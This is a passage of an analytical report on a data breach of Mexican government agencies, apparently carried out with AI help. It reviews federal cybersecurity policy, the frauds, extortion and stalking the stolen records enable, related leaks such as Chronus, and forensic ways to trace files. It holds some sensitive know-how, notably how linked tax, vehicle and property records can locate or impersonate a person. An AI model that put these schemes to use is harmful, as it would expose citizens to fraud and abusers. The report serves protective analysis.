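| Old passwords | A second login step for critical systems, administrators and remote access, and a standard process for closing accounts | How often agencies must change passwords and keys |
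| Undivided networks | Segmentation, the fewest possible permissions for each user, and repeated checks of each connection | A date by which agencies must finish |

A 15-day limit for repairing flaws is long compared with the little more than a week in which the attacker compromised six government bodies. But it would still have helped if the flaws were old, because agencies would have repaired them before the attack.

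The second login step would probably have done more than a rule about changing passwords, because the attacker relied heavily on stolen credentials. It could also have blocked the outside connection at SHF. It does less to protect SSH keys and the passwords that programs use to reach databases, because a program can't enter a code. Agencies have to replace those after a breach, but the policy has no general rule for doing so.

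Segmentation divides a network so that someone who breaks into a public web server can't automatically reach the taxpayer database. It would have addressed the problem Gambit found at SAT, where the attacker had logins that worked across the network. The policy makes segmentation part of a broader model called zero trust, in which a system checks every request for access, even those from inside the network.

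Several other measures are relevant to this attack. The policy requires secure standard settings and minimum permissions on servers, which should prevent a limited account from changing a file that runs with full control of the machine. It also calls for software that detects suspicious activity on computers and servers. Agencies must encrypt stored data, but encryption would not have stopped the lookup service, because a database decrypts its contents for anyone with a valid login.

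Central monitoring may be the most important measure. The policy creates a national operations centre to watch federal networks around the clock and an incident response team to coordinate repairs. The centre gathers records from many agencies in one system, so copies would survive if an attacker deleted the logs on one agency's server. Staff there could also notice the same attacker at two agencies, which neither agency could easily do alone.

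Agencies must report critical incidents to the response team within 24 hours, a stricter deadline than any in the data protection law. The rule doesn't require them to notify the public, and they can report only the intrusions they detect.

ATDT's policy describes the monitoring centre and the response team as bodies yet to be created, which agencies will join gradually. So a new monitoring system may not have covered SAT's network in January 2026. If it did, SABG or ATDT should be able to check SAT's account against records that the attacker could not easily alter.

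### Enforcement, money and legislation

The head of each agency is responsible for compliance and must appoint a cybersecurity officer, preferably someone other than the head of IT. This separation is sensible because a head of IT has little incentive to report failures in their own department. The agency must also write a cybersecurity plan and update it at least once a year.

ATDT can audit agencies, test their defences by simulating attacks, and request corrections. It must also assess them each year on a five-level scale. The policy proposes recommending sanctions for agencies that don't apply the minimum controls, but sets no penalties of its own. An agency that can't apply a control can ask for an exception if it documents the reason and puts another safeguard in place. Old systems, which are the most likely to have unpatched flaws, sometimes need such exceptions.

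The policy doesn't set aside any money. Under it, ATDT's cybersecurity office is to guide agencies' investment priorities, but the agencies have to find the funds themselves. Article 24 of the data protection law, in the Cámara de Diputados text, requires agencies to devote resources to protecting personal data but doesn't set an amount. Replacing old systems and dividing a large network can take years, so without a budget the requirements may change little at the agencies that need them most.

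Mexico also had no general cybersecurity law for the policy to build on. The legal foundations listed in the policy include the constitution, the law on the federal administration, ATDT's internal rules and the national development plan, but no cybersecurity statute. Members of Congress had proposed such laws for years before the breach, but none had passed. ATDT argues in the policy that Mexico must move beyond fragmented efforts, and this attack is a good example of why. But an agency's policy can bind only the federal administration. Extending the same minimum standards to civil registries, state databases and INE would require legislation, and probably federal money for the poorer states.

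### Defences reported by December 2026

By December 2026 the federal government had temporarily closed websites and blocked millions of intrusion attempts, according to Periódico Zócalo's *México enfrenta récord de ciberataques y brecha tecnológica*. The newspaper describes the government as rushing to strengthen its defences but still behind in the technology needed to protect its institutions.

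Closing a website can stop an attack and give administrators time to fix a flaw. It also cuts people off from a public service, so a government that has to do it often probably lacks better options. Closing the site doesn't remove an intruder who has already moved to other servers.

The number of blocked attempts is a poor measure of whether the government is safer. ATDT's policy cites an even larger figure from the security company Fortinet, more than 324 billion attempted attacks on Mexico in 2024. Such totals consist mostly of automated probes, which are easy to block. They rise when attackers send more probes or when agencies install better sensors, and they don't count intruders who log in with stolen passwords.

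More useful measures would be the share of critical flaws that agencies fix on time, the number of administrator accounts that can still be opened with only a password, and how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices. For the agencies in Gambit's report, the most urgent figure is how many of the stolen passwords and keys still work.

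## What the stolen data lets criminals do to citizens

Most of the records on Gambit's list contain lasting details like birth dates and home addresses. Agencies can cancel stolen passwords, but people can't change their birth dates, and few will move house because a stranger has their address. These details help criminals impersonate others or frighten the people they describe, though they rarely let a thief take money straight from a bank account.

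In the table, "observed" means that authorities or surveys have recorded the crime in Mexico, wherever the criminals got their data. "Inferred" means that the stolen files would make the crime possible, but this report has no evidence of it from Mexico.

| Risk | Data the criminal needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and accounts in another person's name | Name, CURP, address and usually a picture of a voter card | Observed |
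| Tax identity theft | Name, RFC and CURP, and for some schemes a SAT password or e.firma | Observed |
| False tax status certificates | The details printed on a real certificate | Inferred, though fraud with false documents is observed |
| Callers posing as SAT or a bank | A phone number and a few true details | Observed, but the use of stolen government records is inferred |
| Extortion | A phone number or address, and ideally details of a car, home or family | Observed, but the use of vehicle and property files is inferred |
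| Abusers finding their victims | Name and current address | Inferred |
| Misuse of public employees' identities | A working password or access to a mailbox | Observed for stolen logins, inferred for impersonation |

### What the official figures count

Fraud was already Mexico's most common crime before the attack. The best figures come from ENVIPE, a yearly survey in which the statistics office, INEGI, asks adults about crimes they suffered, including those they never reported. INEGI estimated about 8.1 million frauds in 2025, nearly a quarter of all the crimes the survey covers (Rivera, 2026, *Fraude se consolida como el delito más frecuente en México*). The rate rose from 3,319 frauds per 100,000 people in 2012 to 8,290 in 2025.

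The attack began on 27 December 2025, so these figures are only a baseline for measuring its effects. INEGI's results for 2026 should appear around September 2027. A separate city survey by INEGI (2026) found that 31.0% of households had a victim of robbery, extortion or fraud in the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't separate fraud from street robbery.

ENVIPE also measures identity theft poorly. The questionnaire (INEGI, 2025) defines bank fraud as someone using the respondent's cheque book, card number or account without permission, or giving them counterfeit money. It defines consumer fraud as paying for something that didn't arrive as agreed. A loan that a thief takes out in someone else's name fits neither definition well, because the thief doesn't use the victim's own account. The survey therefore probably misses much of the fraud that this breach makes easier.

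Condusef, the agency that protects users of financial services, counts complaints instead. It recorded 2.48 million claims of possible fraud in the first half of 2025, according to an industry article, Vocero's *En 2025, las identidades sintéticas crecieron 1200 %*. IMCP's *SHCP / Más coordinación, más prevención* (2026) gives only 43,871 matters with possible financial harm for the first half of 2026. Fraud can't have fallen that much in a year, so the larger figure probably includes every claim customers made to their banks, and the smaller one only those that reached Condusef.

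Estimates of identity theft differ even more:

- Cámara de Diputados' *CPP pide a CNBV y Condusef reforzar seguridad de plataformas electrónicas* (2024) reports 1,550 bank claims for possible identity theft in the first half of 2023, or about nine a day.
- A Condusef presentation on the Gobierno de México website puts identity theft at two in every 100 fraud claims in 2015. It counted customers who complained about a financial product they didn't recognise.
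- An article promoting a credit bureau, published by Vocero, puts it at 40% of financial fraud.

The 40% figure is probably based on a much looser definition, such as one that includes any use of a stolen card number. Condusef's 2015 definition is closer to the crime that matters here. Two per cent of 2.48 million claims would be about 50,000 in six months. This is only a rough guess because the percentage is more than ten years old, but it is more believable than 1,550 or a million.

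### Loans and accounts in another person's name

The thief applies online with the victim's name, birth date, CURP and address, attaches a picture of a voter card and directs the money to an account they control. The stolen files could supply the personal details for tens of millions of applications, but few, if any, of the pictures. Gambit reports only 13,800 copied voter card records, and those may not include images, so the thief would need a forged card or a scan from another leak.

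Fraud claims in January to May 2026 were up 18% from a year earlier at banks and almost 49% at Sofipos and Sofomes, two kinds of smaller, non-bank lender, according to IMCP's *CONDUSEF y SEPROBAN unen esfuerzos para fortalecer el combate al fraude financiero* (2026). The faster rise at these lenders is consistent with thieves applying for loans where identity checks are weaker, but the figures cover every kind of fraud, and the lenders may simply have gained customers.

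If the lender accepts that the borrower was an impostor, it loses the money. Until then the victim has a debt on their credit record, and often learns of it from a debt collector or a refused application. Nobody owes a loan they never agreed to, although the credit bureau's article in Vocero warns readers that they will have to pay debts like these. But the victim has to convince the lender, which is harder when every detail on the impostor's application is correct.

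A bank account that a thief opens in the victim's name can stay hidden longer because it creates no debt. The thief can use it to receive money from other frauds, and investigators who trace that money will come to the victim first.

### Tax identity theft

In 2006, criminals forged a voter card in the name of a young woman from Nayarit. All the details were hers except the photograph and signature, according to IMCP's *PRODECON / Denuncia robo de identidad multimillonario* (2016). They registered her with the tax authority, SAT, as an alcohol wholesaler and made bank deposits in her name, for which SAT claimed more than 1.8 billion pesos from her. The taxpayers' ombudsman, PRODECON (2016), called it the largest identity theft on its records.

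The forgers needed only accurate text to make that card, and most of the stolen files contain it. The rest of the scheme would be harder today because SAT already has most adults on its register. A thief would usually have to change an existing registration, which requires the taxpayer's SAT password or e.firma. There is no report that Gambit's attacker obtained e.firma keys.

People steal tax identities largely to sell false invoices. SAT's *Empresas factureras* (2020) describes companies that issue invoices for sales that never happened. Their customers use the invoices to claim false expenses and pay less tax, or to disguise bribes and other illegal payments as ordinary purchases. These companies need an owner on paper, and a person who doesn't know they have been named as the owner can't demand a share or talk to the police.

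SAT (2019) confirmed 8,204 of these companies between 2014 and June 2019. They issued 8.8 million false invoices that nobody had cancelled, an average of more than 1,000 each. These old figures show the size of the trade in false invoices, but not how many of the owners were victims.

The stolen data would also help an employer claim wages as an expense for people who don't work there. A copy of SAT's register would supply the details each payslip has to match, and the people named wouldn't have to sign anything. This use of the data is inferred.

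The treasury loses the tax in all these schemes, but SAT pursues the person whose name is on the register. That person may discover the fraud when SAT refuses a refund, when a pre-filled tax return shows wages from an unknown employer, or when a tax demand arrives. They then have to prove with bank records and legal documents that the business was never theirs. If they fail, the consequences can be serious, because SAT treats false invoices as a form of tax fraud. El Cronista reports prison sentences of three to nine years for frauds above about 2.6 million pesos.

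### False tax status certificates

Suppliers probably have the most to lose from forged certificates that carry a real taxpayer's data. A fraudster could order goods on credit in a real company's name, attach the forged certificate and give a different delivery address. The supplier loses the goods, and the company finds out when the bill arrives. A fraudster could also pose as a supplier and tell its customers that its bank details have changed, attaching a forged certificate to the message.

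A tenant might use a certificate in someone else's name as proof of income and then stop paying rent. The landlord may sue the person named on the certificate. Someone could also take a job under another person's RFC, and the wages would appear on that person's tax record.

There is no official count of these frauds. Zócalo's *Fraude y extorsión, los delitos de mayor incidencia en Coahuila* (2026) lists false documents among the most common methods of fraud in the northern state of Coahuila, but that category includes much more than tax certificates.

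### Callers who know real details

SAT has identified at least 18 fake social media profiles that use its name and logo, El Cronista reports. The scammers behind them promise refunds or quick solutions to tax problems to get people's passwords, RFCs and bank details. Scams like these go out to everyone, and most people can tell that the sender knows nothing about them.

A caller with the stolen records could recite a person's correct RFC, address and tax regime, then ask for something the records lack, such as a code that a bank has just sent to the person's phone. Many people would take the correct details as proof that the call was genuine. The caller would also need a phone number. It is uncertain whether the attacker copied phone numbers from SAT, but other leaks contain millions of them.

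Banorte's *¿Sabes quién te llama?*, a leaflet with advice from Condusef, says that no financial institution calls to ask for personal data or to check card numbers. Customers who get such a call should hang up and verify it independently, however much the caller knows. Victims often bear the loss themselves, because they gave out the code or made the transfer and the bank can argue that they authorised the payment.

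There is no separate figure for this kind of fraud either. ENVIPE's definition of extortion includes using deception to demand money, so a false tax demand by phone could count as extortion rather than fraud.

### Extortion

Extortion is almost as common as fraud. INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública (ENVIPE)* (2025) estimates 5,971 cases per 100,000 adults in 2024, or about 5.7 million in total. The survey counts a demand as extortion whether or not the victim pays. Hernández (2026), in *Extorsiones pegan a uno de cada 7 hogares en el país*, reports that extortion affects one household in seven.

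In a typical extortion call, the caller claims to belong to a criminal group and demands money to leave the family alone. The caller may be far away and know only the phone number. Someone with the vehicle file could name the target's car, licence plate and street, which would sound as if a gang had been watching the house. Property records could help the caller choose people who own valuable property.

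The vehicle and property owner files came from Estado de México and the civil records from Mexico City. *ENVIPE* (Piz, 2026) reports that these two places had the country's highest rates of crime victims in 2025, so people there have more reason than most to believe a threat. The rates were 31,889 victims per 100,000 people in Estado de México and 34,930 in Mexico City, compared with 23,473 nationally.

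Victims of extortion know about the crime immediately but can't easily tell whether the caller is bluffing. Most people who know about the breach would still be frightened to hear a caller recite their address, and treating every threat as empty would be bad advice. The police rarely find out whether a threat was real, since INEGI found that 97% of extortions in 2024 never led to an investigation.

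### Domestic violence victims

An abuser could use the Jalisco files to find his victim's new address. He could also learn that she had reported him, or which relative had helped her.

The risk extends to women who never appeared in those files. A woman who moved to escape an abuser may have given her new address to SAT or used it to register a car. If the attacker copied those records and someone later sells them, the abuser could search for her by name. He would need no technical skill if the seller ran a lookup service, as the attacker did.

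Family violence was among the three most common types of incident reported to 911 in 2025, according to INEGI (2026). There are no figures on how often abusers use leaked data to find victims. Police would rarely learn how an abuser got an address, and some victims never report the abuse. In INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública 2025 (ENVIPE)* (2025), 7.5% of women who didn't report a crime gave fear of the aggressor as the reason, compared with 4.5% of men.

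The most serious risk on the list is that an abuser could use a leaked address to find a woman who has moved to escape him, although this affects far fewer people than fraud does. She may not learn of the leak before he arrives, and she may have to move again, whereas a bank can refund money lost to fraud.

### Public employees' identities

Someone with an employee's working password could look up citizens' records and sell them. They could also use an employee's mailbox to ask another agency for a file or send citizens a convincing demand for payment. The attacker compromised the email server of Mexico City's health department, where both kinds of email would have been possible.

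Criminals have already used stolen logins against Mexican public bodies, in this breach and apparently in the ransomware attack on the state housing bank SHF. The stolen data could also let criminals impersonate a named official by email or phone, though this is an inference. There is no official count of either kind of attack.

The agency and the citizens in its files suffer most of the harm, but an employee whose password is stolen is at risk too. Access logs show only whose password was used, so an innocent employee could be investigated for an intruder's searches, and may first hear of the theft from the investigators. Police officers, judges and inspectors also have to worry that their home addresses are in the tax or vehicle files.

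### An invented case

Laura is a freelance designer who was born in Mexico City and lives in Toluca, in Estado de México. She owns a car and a small flat, which she moved out of last year and now rents out. Suppose the attacker copied all the files in full and the property record includes the flat's address.

| File | What it shows about Laura | What connects it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | RFC, CURP, current address, and a tax regime for rental income | RFC and CURP |
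| Vehicles | Licence plate, RFC and the flat's address, which she never updated | RFC |
| Property | Her name as owner of the flat | Name and address |
| Civil registry | Her parents' names and her daughter's birth | CURP and names |

Someone who saw Laura's car in the street could look up its licence plate in the vehicle file and find her name and the address of her old flat. They could then use the RFC in the same row to find her SAT record, which lists her current address.

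The combined files also show that Laura probably has a tenant, because she owns the flat, lives elsewhere and pays tax on rent. A fraudster could write to the tenant in her name, attach a forged tax certificate and ask for next month's rent to be paid into a different account. No single file would show that this fraud was possible. The tenant loses a month's rent, or Laura does if they can't agree who should bear the loss, and they both find out when she asks why the rent is late.

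A caller posing as the tax authority, SAT, could ask Laura about undeclared rent from that flat, and she would probably assume only SAT could know about it. An extortionist could mention her daughter by name.

Even combined, the data contains no bank account number or photograph and possibly no phone number, so a thief would need more data to borrow money in Laura's name. Matching records by name is also unreliable, because many people in Mexico share a first name and both surnames. A careless criminal could link Laura to someone else's house and demand money based on that mistake.

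### What people can replace

| Identifier | Can a person replace it? |
|---|---|
| Password | Yes, in minutes |
| e.firma | Yes, by revoking it with SAT and getting a new one |
| Voter card | Partly, since a new card has a new card number but the same name and CURP |
| Phone number and email address | Yes, with some inconvenience |
| Licence plate | Yes, by registering the car again and paying a fee |
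| Home address | Only by moving |
| RFC and CURP | Not because of a theft, since both come mostly from name and birth data |
| Birth date, birthplace and parents | No |
| Fingerprints and face | No |

Revoking an e.firma stops new signatures but doesn't cancel documents a thief has already signed. A taxpayer who revokes one should also check what someone may have filed or signed with it.

The RFC and CURP can change when the authorities correct an error or a person legally changes their name. But a new CURP based on the same birth data would be almost identical to the old one, and every school, bank and clinic would have to update its records. Giving everyone in the stolen files a new number would cause more trouble than it prevented. Banks and agencies could more realistically treat these numbers as public and stop accepting them as proof of identity.

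### Which protective steps work

None of these sources measures how well the steps work, so the case for each rests on how the fraud operates.

Credit reports are the best way to check for fraudulent loans. Mexico's credit bureaus provide one free every 12 months, and it helps to request reports from both Buró de Crédito and Círculo de Crédito because a lender may report to only one. A loan appears on a report only after the lender has recorded it. An alert can give an earlier warning, and a freeze can stop lenders from seeing the report, which should make them refuse the loan.

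Someone who finds a false loan should tell the lender and the credit bureau immediately, then file a claim with Condusef, according to Universidad Veracruzana's *Aunque te vengan con cuentos, no sueltes tus datos* (2021). El Cronista also advises keeping evidence, such as screenshots of suspicious messages and phone numbers. A criminal complaint is also worth making because its date helps show a lender or SAT that the victim objected as soon as they knew, though it is unlikely to lead to an arrest. Victims reported only nine in 100 crimes in 2025, and one in 100 ended well for the victim, according to Vanguardia's *Solo uno de cada 100 delitos en México tuvo una resolución positiva* (2026).

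People can check for tax fraud by logging in to SAT's website and looking for invoices, payslips or employers they don't recognise. Checking every few months is better than waiting for the annual return. Some states also offer to alert owners when someone files a document about their property.

The most effective steps are up to businesses and government:

| Who | What they should do | What it would prevent |
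|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Compare the applicant's face or fingerprints with INE's records | Loans with a forged voter card |
| Employers, landlords and suppliers | Check the certificate's QR code and confirm the request through a phone number they already had | Fraud with forged certificates |
| SAT | Tell taxpayers through their existing contact details whenever someone changes their registration | False companies and activities |
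| Agencies | Cancel stolen passwords and keys | Further searches by intruders |
| Jalisco | Warn domestic violence victims privately and help them move if necessary | Abusers finding them unprepared |

Better use of complaints would help too. In July 2026 Condusef agreed to share information with the government's financial intelligence unit, but IMCP notes that the agreement excludes personal and banking data. This protects victims' privacy and still lets the unit look for patterns in the complaints, but the unit can't use the agreement to check whether victims' names are in the stolen files.

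Citizens can't delete the attacker's copies, find out who has looked them up or make a lender check a photograph. They can learn which files they are in only if an agency, or someone else who has the files, tells them. A woman hiding from an abuser needs to know this before anyone else uses the data.

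## Other leaks of the same data and the difficulty of tracing harm

Nobody has publicly reported the sale, publication or fraudulent use of data from the AI-assisted breach. A web search on 6 December 2026 found no listings or public copies of the data. The search didn't separately cover fraud cases, and a web search can't reach closed forums or private channels on Telegram, the messaging app where much stolen data is traded. The tool that forged tax status certificates is still the closest thing to evidence of how the attacker meant to use the data.

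The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because someone who bought the files to commit fraud would keep quiet about it. *Evaluating Mexico's New Cybersecurity Plan* (2026), a threat survey by Recorded Future, which monitors criminal forums, doesn't mention a sale, but it doesn't mention the breach either.

The survey is more useful as a measure of how much other data is for sale. Recorded Future found nearly 500 references to forum posts about attacks on Mexican targets between January 2020 and April 2026, from 308 usernames. It notes that sellers recycle and resell the same data. A caller who knows someone's taxpayer number and address could have got them from many places.

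### The Chronus leak

In late January 2026, while the attacker Gambit described was still active, a group called Chronus published about 2.3 terabytes of data from Mexican institutions. Salles Sainz Grant Thornton's *Ciberataque filtró datos de instituciones federales, estatales y partidistas en México* (2026), a press release from an accounting and consulting firm, estimates that 36 to 36.5 million people were affected, more than a quarter of the population. The Mexican security company Silikn, which counted at least 25 institutions, is the source of the higher figure. The authorities have not corroborated that figure, according to Particle.news' *Mexico’s Digital Agency Says No New Federal Data Leak After ‘Chronus’ Claims*.

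The institutions named include SAT, the social security institute IMSS, the public health service IMSS Bienestar, the education and health ministries, several state and municipal governments, and Morena, the governing party. Riviera Maya News also lists the National Institute of Perinatology. The files reportedly contained names, addresses, phone numbers, CURPs, RFCs, social security numbers and some medical data.

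Salles Sainz Grant Thornton attributes 1.8 of the leak's 2.3 terabytes to the register of the *Sistema de Protección Social en Salud*, a public health insurance scheme that the government replaced in 2020. Much of the data may therefore be at least six years old, unless a later agency kept the register up to date. The Morena file listed only 26,899 members, and the party denied that anyone had hacked its systems.

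Chronus had already released data from at least 20 public institutions on 30 December 2025, according to Riviera Maya News' *Massive 2026 Hack in Mexico*. They included SAT, IMSS Bienestar, state courts and the government of Mexico City. SABG opened its data protection investigations the next day, so this release probably prompted them.

ATDT, the federal digital agency, said after the January leak that it had found no exposure of sensitive data and no compromise of the federal government's core systems. It attributed the files to earlier leaks and said the access points were obsolete platforms that outside suppliers ran for state governments and decentralised agencies. Some of the systems were more than 20 years old, according to Salles Sainz Grant Thornton. ATDT also acknowledged that intruders had used valid usernames and passwords, which it then disabled.

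The age of the health register supports ATDT's claim that the data was old, and so does Chronus's reputation. Rankiteo's *IMSS Bienestar and Mexican Government*, a summary of a Dark Reading article, reports that the group often bundles old breaches under its own name to look more capable.

But not everything seems to have been old. The passwords still worked until ATDT disabled them, so anyone who had them could have copied current data before then. The claim about sensitive data is also hard to accept if the medical records are genuine, because Mexican law treats health data as sensitive, though ATDT may have used "sensitive" in a narrower sense.

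ATDT's assurance about core systems also conflicts with Gambit's account that an attacker had broken into SAT's network about a month earlier. ATDT was responding to the Chronus files and may not have checked for other intruders.

### Whether Chronus was Gambit's attacker

No published evidence directly ties Chronus to the AI-assisted breach. Both cases involved SAT data and valid passwords, but so did many other thefts. Chronus also behaves very differently from the attacker Gambit described, who announced nothing. According to Recorded Future, Chronus defaces websites, announces its leaks on Telegram and offers some data for exclusive sale.

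The amounts of data don't match either. The Chronus files are about 15 times the size of the 150 gigabytes that Gambit reported. Even if Gambit measured compressed files that would expand fivefold, most of the Chronus data must have come from elsewhere. The Chronus data averages about 63,000 bytes per person, enough for a photograph and many pages of text, while the data Gambit reported averages about 340 bytes per record. A small part could still overlap, and comparing the SAT rows in the two sets would show whether it does.

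An internet address that both Oasis Security and Unit 42 list may indirectly link the breach to the later campaign that CloudSEK attributes to MexicanMafia. According to Recorded Future, Chronus merged in March 2026 with "Mexican Mafia Team" (presumably the same group as MexicanMafia) to form "Chronus Mafia".

The merger came after the breach and the January leak, so it is weak evidence of who was working together earlier. The shared address and CloudSEK's attribution are also uncertain. If each of these three steps had an even chance of being correct, all three would be correct about one time in eight.

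ThreatCluster's *Operation Escaneo Targets Latin American Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an automated summary of CloudSEK's findings, overstates the link. It attributes the theft of more than 150 gigabytes to MexicanMafia's campaign, but that figure probably comes from Gambit's account of the other breach.

### The report of 405 million records

In June 2026 the Puebla news site e-consulta reported that hackers had stolen 405 million records from nine Mexican bodies (*Hackean 9 dependencias mexicanas y roban 405 millones de registros, reportan*, 2026). The story could easily be mistaken for a late account of Gambit's findings, which also involve nine bodies and hundreds of millions of records.

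The story is probably about something else. Its summary names SAT, IMSS Bienestar, UNAM (the national university), Fonacot (the state lender) and Llave MX (the federal login for online government services). Of these five, only SAT is on Gambit's list.

It is unclear whether this data was newly stolen or repackaged from earlier thefts. Chronus had already published files attributed to SAT and IMSS Bienestar, so a seller could have reused those. Reuse is a harder explanation for the Llave MX records, because the current federal government introduced Llave MX after taking office in October 2024, and any genuine records from it must be fairly recent. The collection may therefore combine old and new data.

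The SAT part could in principle have come from the attacker Gambit described, which would make it the first known publication of data from the breach. Nothing in e-consulta's summary suggests this, and SAT data could have leaked in many other ways.

### Voter lists, insiders and call centres

The 2016 voter list leak, which came from Movimiento Ciudadano's copy, still covers more people than any other except the one Gambit reported. The party claimed that someone had hacked it, but Amazon, whose server held the list, denied this. The website that published *Following massive data leak, Mexico restricts information on voter lists* later reported that the party was fined almost $2 million.

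Weeks after finding that list, the security researcher Chris Vickery found a second one, with data on 2,072,585 voters. *A second inadequately secured Mexican voter list exposes data* (Dissent, 2016) reports that INE's first inquiries linked the second list to the state of Sinaloa.

Data also leaks through people with authorised access. In the first half of 2026, SAT reported 74 of its own officials to federal prosecutors, mostly for illicit access to its systems and misuse of their powers, according to unomásuno's *Acusados 74 de sus funcionarios del SAT por uso ilícito de atribuciones* (2026). SAT reported another 105 to its internal control office. These are accusations, and they don't show how many officials sold data. But an official who looks up a taxpayer sees the same current details that the attacker's lookup service returned, so a fraudster with up-to-date tax data could have got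 it from an official or from the service.

Someone also offered a database of about 20 million IMSS pensioners for 50,000 pesos, El Cronista reports. IMSS denied a hack but acknowledged that staff might have misused their access. A security expert who checked samples found them genuine, according to Riviera Maya News' *IMSS Hack Exposes 20 Million Pensioners’ Data*.

Taxpayers' own computers are another source of stolen data. Recorded Future ranks Mexico among the five countries with the most victims of infostealers, programs that collect saved passwords and other files from infected machines. It also describes Fenix, a network of infected computers whose operators have targeted Mexican taxpayers since 2024 with imitations of SAT's website.

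Private companies lose much of the same data. On 22 September 2026 someone offered about 12.9 million records on Telegram, supposedly from several call centres. They included names, addresses, birth dates, RFCs, telephone numbers and bank details, according to Noe's *Investigan venta de datos personales* (2026). Tribuna's *Anticorrupción investiga la venta ilegal de casi 13 millones de datos personales* (2026) reports that SABG obtained a sample of 13,000 records and found the names of banks and shops in it. SABG opened an investigation two days after the post.

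| Source | Size | Data also on Gambit's list | Data that would add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter lists, 2016 | 93.4 million and 2.1 million | Names, addresses | Voter identity numbers |
| Banorte customers, 2022 | 10 million | Names, RFCs | Bank balances |
| IMSS pensioners | About 20 million | Names, addresses, CURPs | Social security numbers, illnesses |
| Chronus, 2026 | Up to 36.5 million | Names, addresses, RFCs, CURPs | Telephone numbers, social security numbers, medical data |
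| Call centres, 2026 | 12.9 million | Names, addresses, birth dates, RFCs | Telephone numbers, bank details |
| SAT officials | Unknown | Anything the official can look up | Possibly income and tax returns |

The Banorte row comes from Krebs on Security (2022), a security news site. The list could be much longer, since TecnetOne, a security vendor, says databases from INE, SAT, IMSS and several banks have circulated on forums and Telegram since 2022.

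### How an investigator could match a file to a breach

The newest record in a stolen file shows the earliest date the file could have been copied. SAT's register is especially useful for this because it grew by an average of about 5,000 active taxpayers a day between the end of 2021 and January 2026, so the latest registrations in a complete copy would date the theft almost to the day. A copy whose latest registrations were from January 2026 could plausibly have come from the attack Gambit described, which ended in February, but one with registrations from May 2026 could not.

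Sellers often merge files, so an investigator has to date each part separately. Changes of address help. If a woman moved in November 2025 and told SAT at once, a row with her old address probably came from a copy made before she moved.

The fields in a file can show which database it came from. For example, few databases other than Estado de México's vehicle file are likely to link licence plates to RFCs for just one state's cars. Internal reference numbers are even better evidence because the public never sees them. But the fields don't show who stole the data, because an employee and an outside attacker who copied the same table on the same day would have identical rows.

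Mistakes made during copying are more helpful for identifying which copy a file came from. If the attacker's download stopped halfway and resumed, the copy might lack a block of rows or contain some twice. A script might cut off long surnames or give a column an unusual name. A file for sale with the same faults as the one Gambit recovered would almost certainly have come from the same copy.

An agency can also plant mistakes in a database by adding invented people, each with a working email address or telephone number that nobody else uses. If a message arrives there, someone has used the data. The agency can put different invented people in each copy it gives to a supplier or political party, to find out whose copy leaked. It has to do this before the theft, and it is unclear whether SAT or any of the other bodies did.

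File names and structure are quick to check but easy to fake. The second voter list in 2016 was in a database called "DBPRI", which led Vickery to suspect the PRI, a political party. Dissent found this plausible but advised waiting for confirmation from INE or the party.

A file's size can also show that a claim about its contents is false. The supposed Aeroméxico database that appeared on Telegram in September 2026 had more than 15 million records in 1.10 gigabytes, according to Cuarto Poder. That leaves at most 73 bytes per record for a name, an email address, two telephone numbers and two dates. This is barely possible if many fields are blank or the file is compressed.

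Gambit is in the best position to identify a file from this breach because it has the attacker's copies to compare with. Gambit and SAT could compare their rows without sharing any personal data. Each would turn its rows into fixed codes with the same secret key, and they would compare only the codes, which would match wherever the rows did.

Linking a fraud to the breach is harder, because the victim usually knows only what the caller said or what a false application contained. Forged certificates are the exception. If Gambit has the script that made them, an investigator could run it with invented data and compare the fonts, spacing and invalid seal with those on certificates that fraudsters have used.

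Statistics could help link harm to the breach even when individual cases can't be traced to it. Comparing people in SAT's register with people outside it would be nearly useless, since most adults are in it. The vehicle file is more promising because it covers only one state. If extortion calls that mention a licence plate rose sharply in Estado de México after January 2026 but not in neighbouring states, the stolen file would be a likely cause. Police would have to record what callers knew to make this comparison possible.

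### How much the breach added to the risk

The breach arguably changed little for most people. Criminals could already buy names, addresses, RFCs and CURPs very cheaply, and fraud was Mexico's most common crime before the attack began.

Banks and agencies sometimes make a weaker version of this argument, that a leak is harmless because the data is old. Banorte said in 2022 that the customer data on sale was outdated and put nobody at risk. Krebs on Security called the bank's dismissal of the incident "baffling". Although a bank balance goes out of date in days, a leaked RFC stays accurate because a person keeps the same one for life.

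The age of the data matters much more for addresses. An abuser could use a current tax or vehicle record to find a woman who moved last year, but not the 2016 voter list. That list also omits the roughly 20 million people who have turned 18 since then. SAT's register includes most of them, and it covers more than twice as many people as the Chronus leak.

A new leak can do more than duplicate data already in circulation, because each leak can fill gaps in the others. Gambit's files may lack telephone numbers, bank details and pictures of voter cards, all of which sellers have offered elsewhere. A fraudster could use the RFC to match a row from the call-centre files to a current tax record, then ring the person and recite their bank, address and tax regime. The tax record would make the call more convincing, and the call-centre files might be the fraudster's only source for the phone number.

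So the added risk is probably small for someone whose address hasn't changed in years and whose details are already in several leaks. It is larger for young adults, people who have moved recently, and vehicle owners in Estado de México. It is largest for the domestic violence victims in Jalisco's files, because none of the other leaks described here includes records like theirs.

The risk depends on whether anyone besides the attacker has the data. If not, only one person or a small group can misuse it, and they can't call millions of people by themselves. If someone sells it, the risk will last for years, because other sellers will copy it, merge it with older files and offer it under new names.
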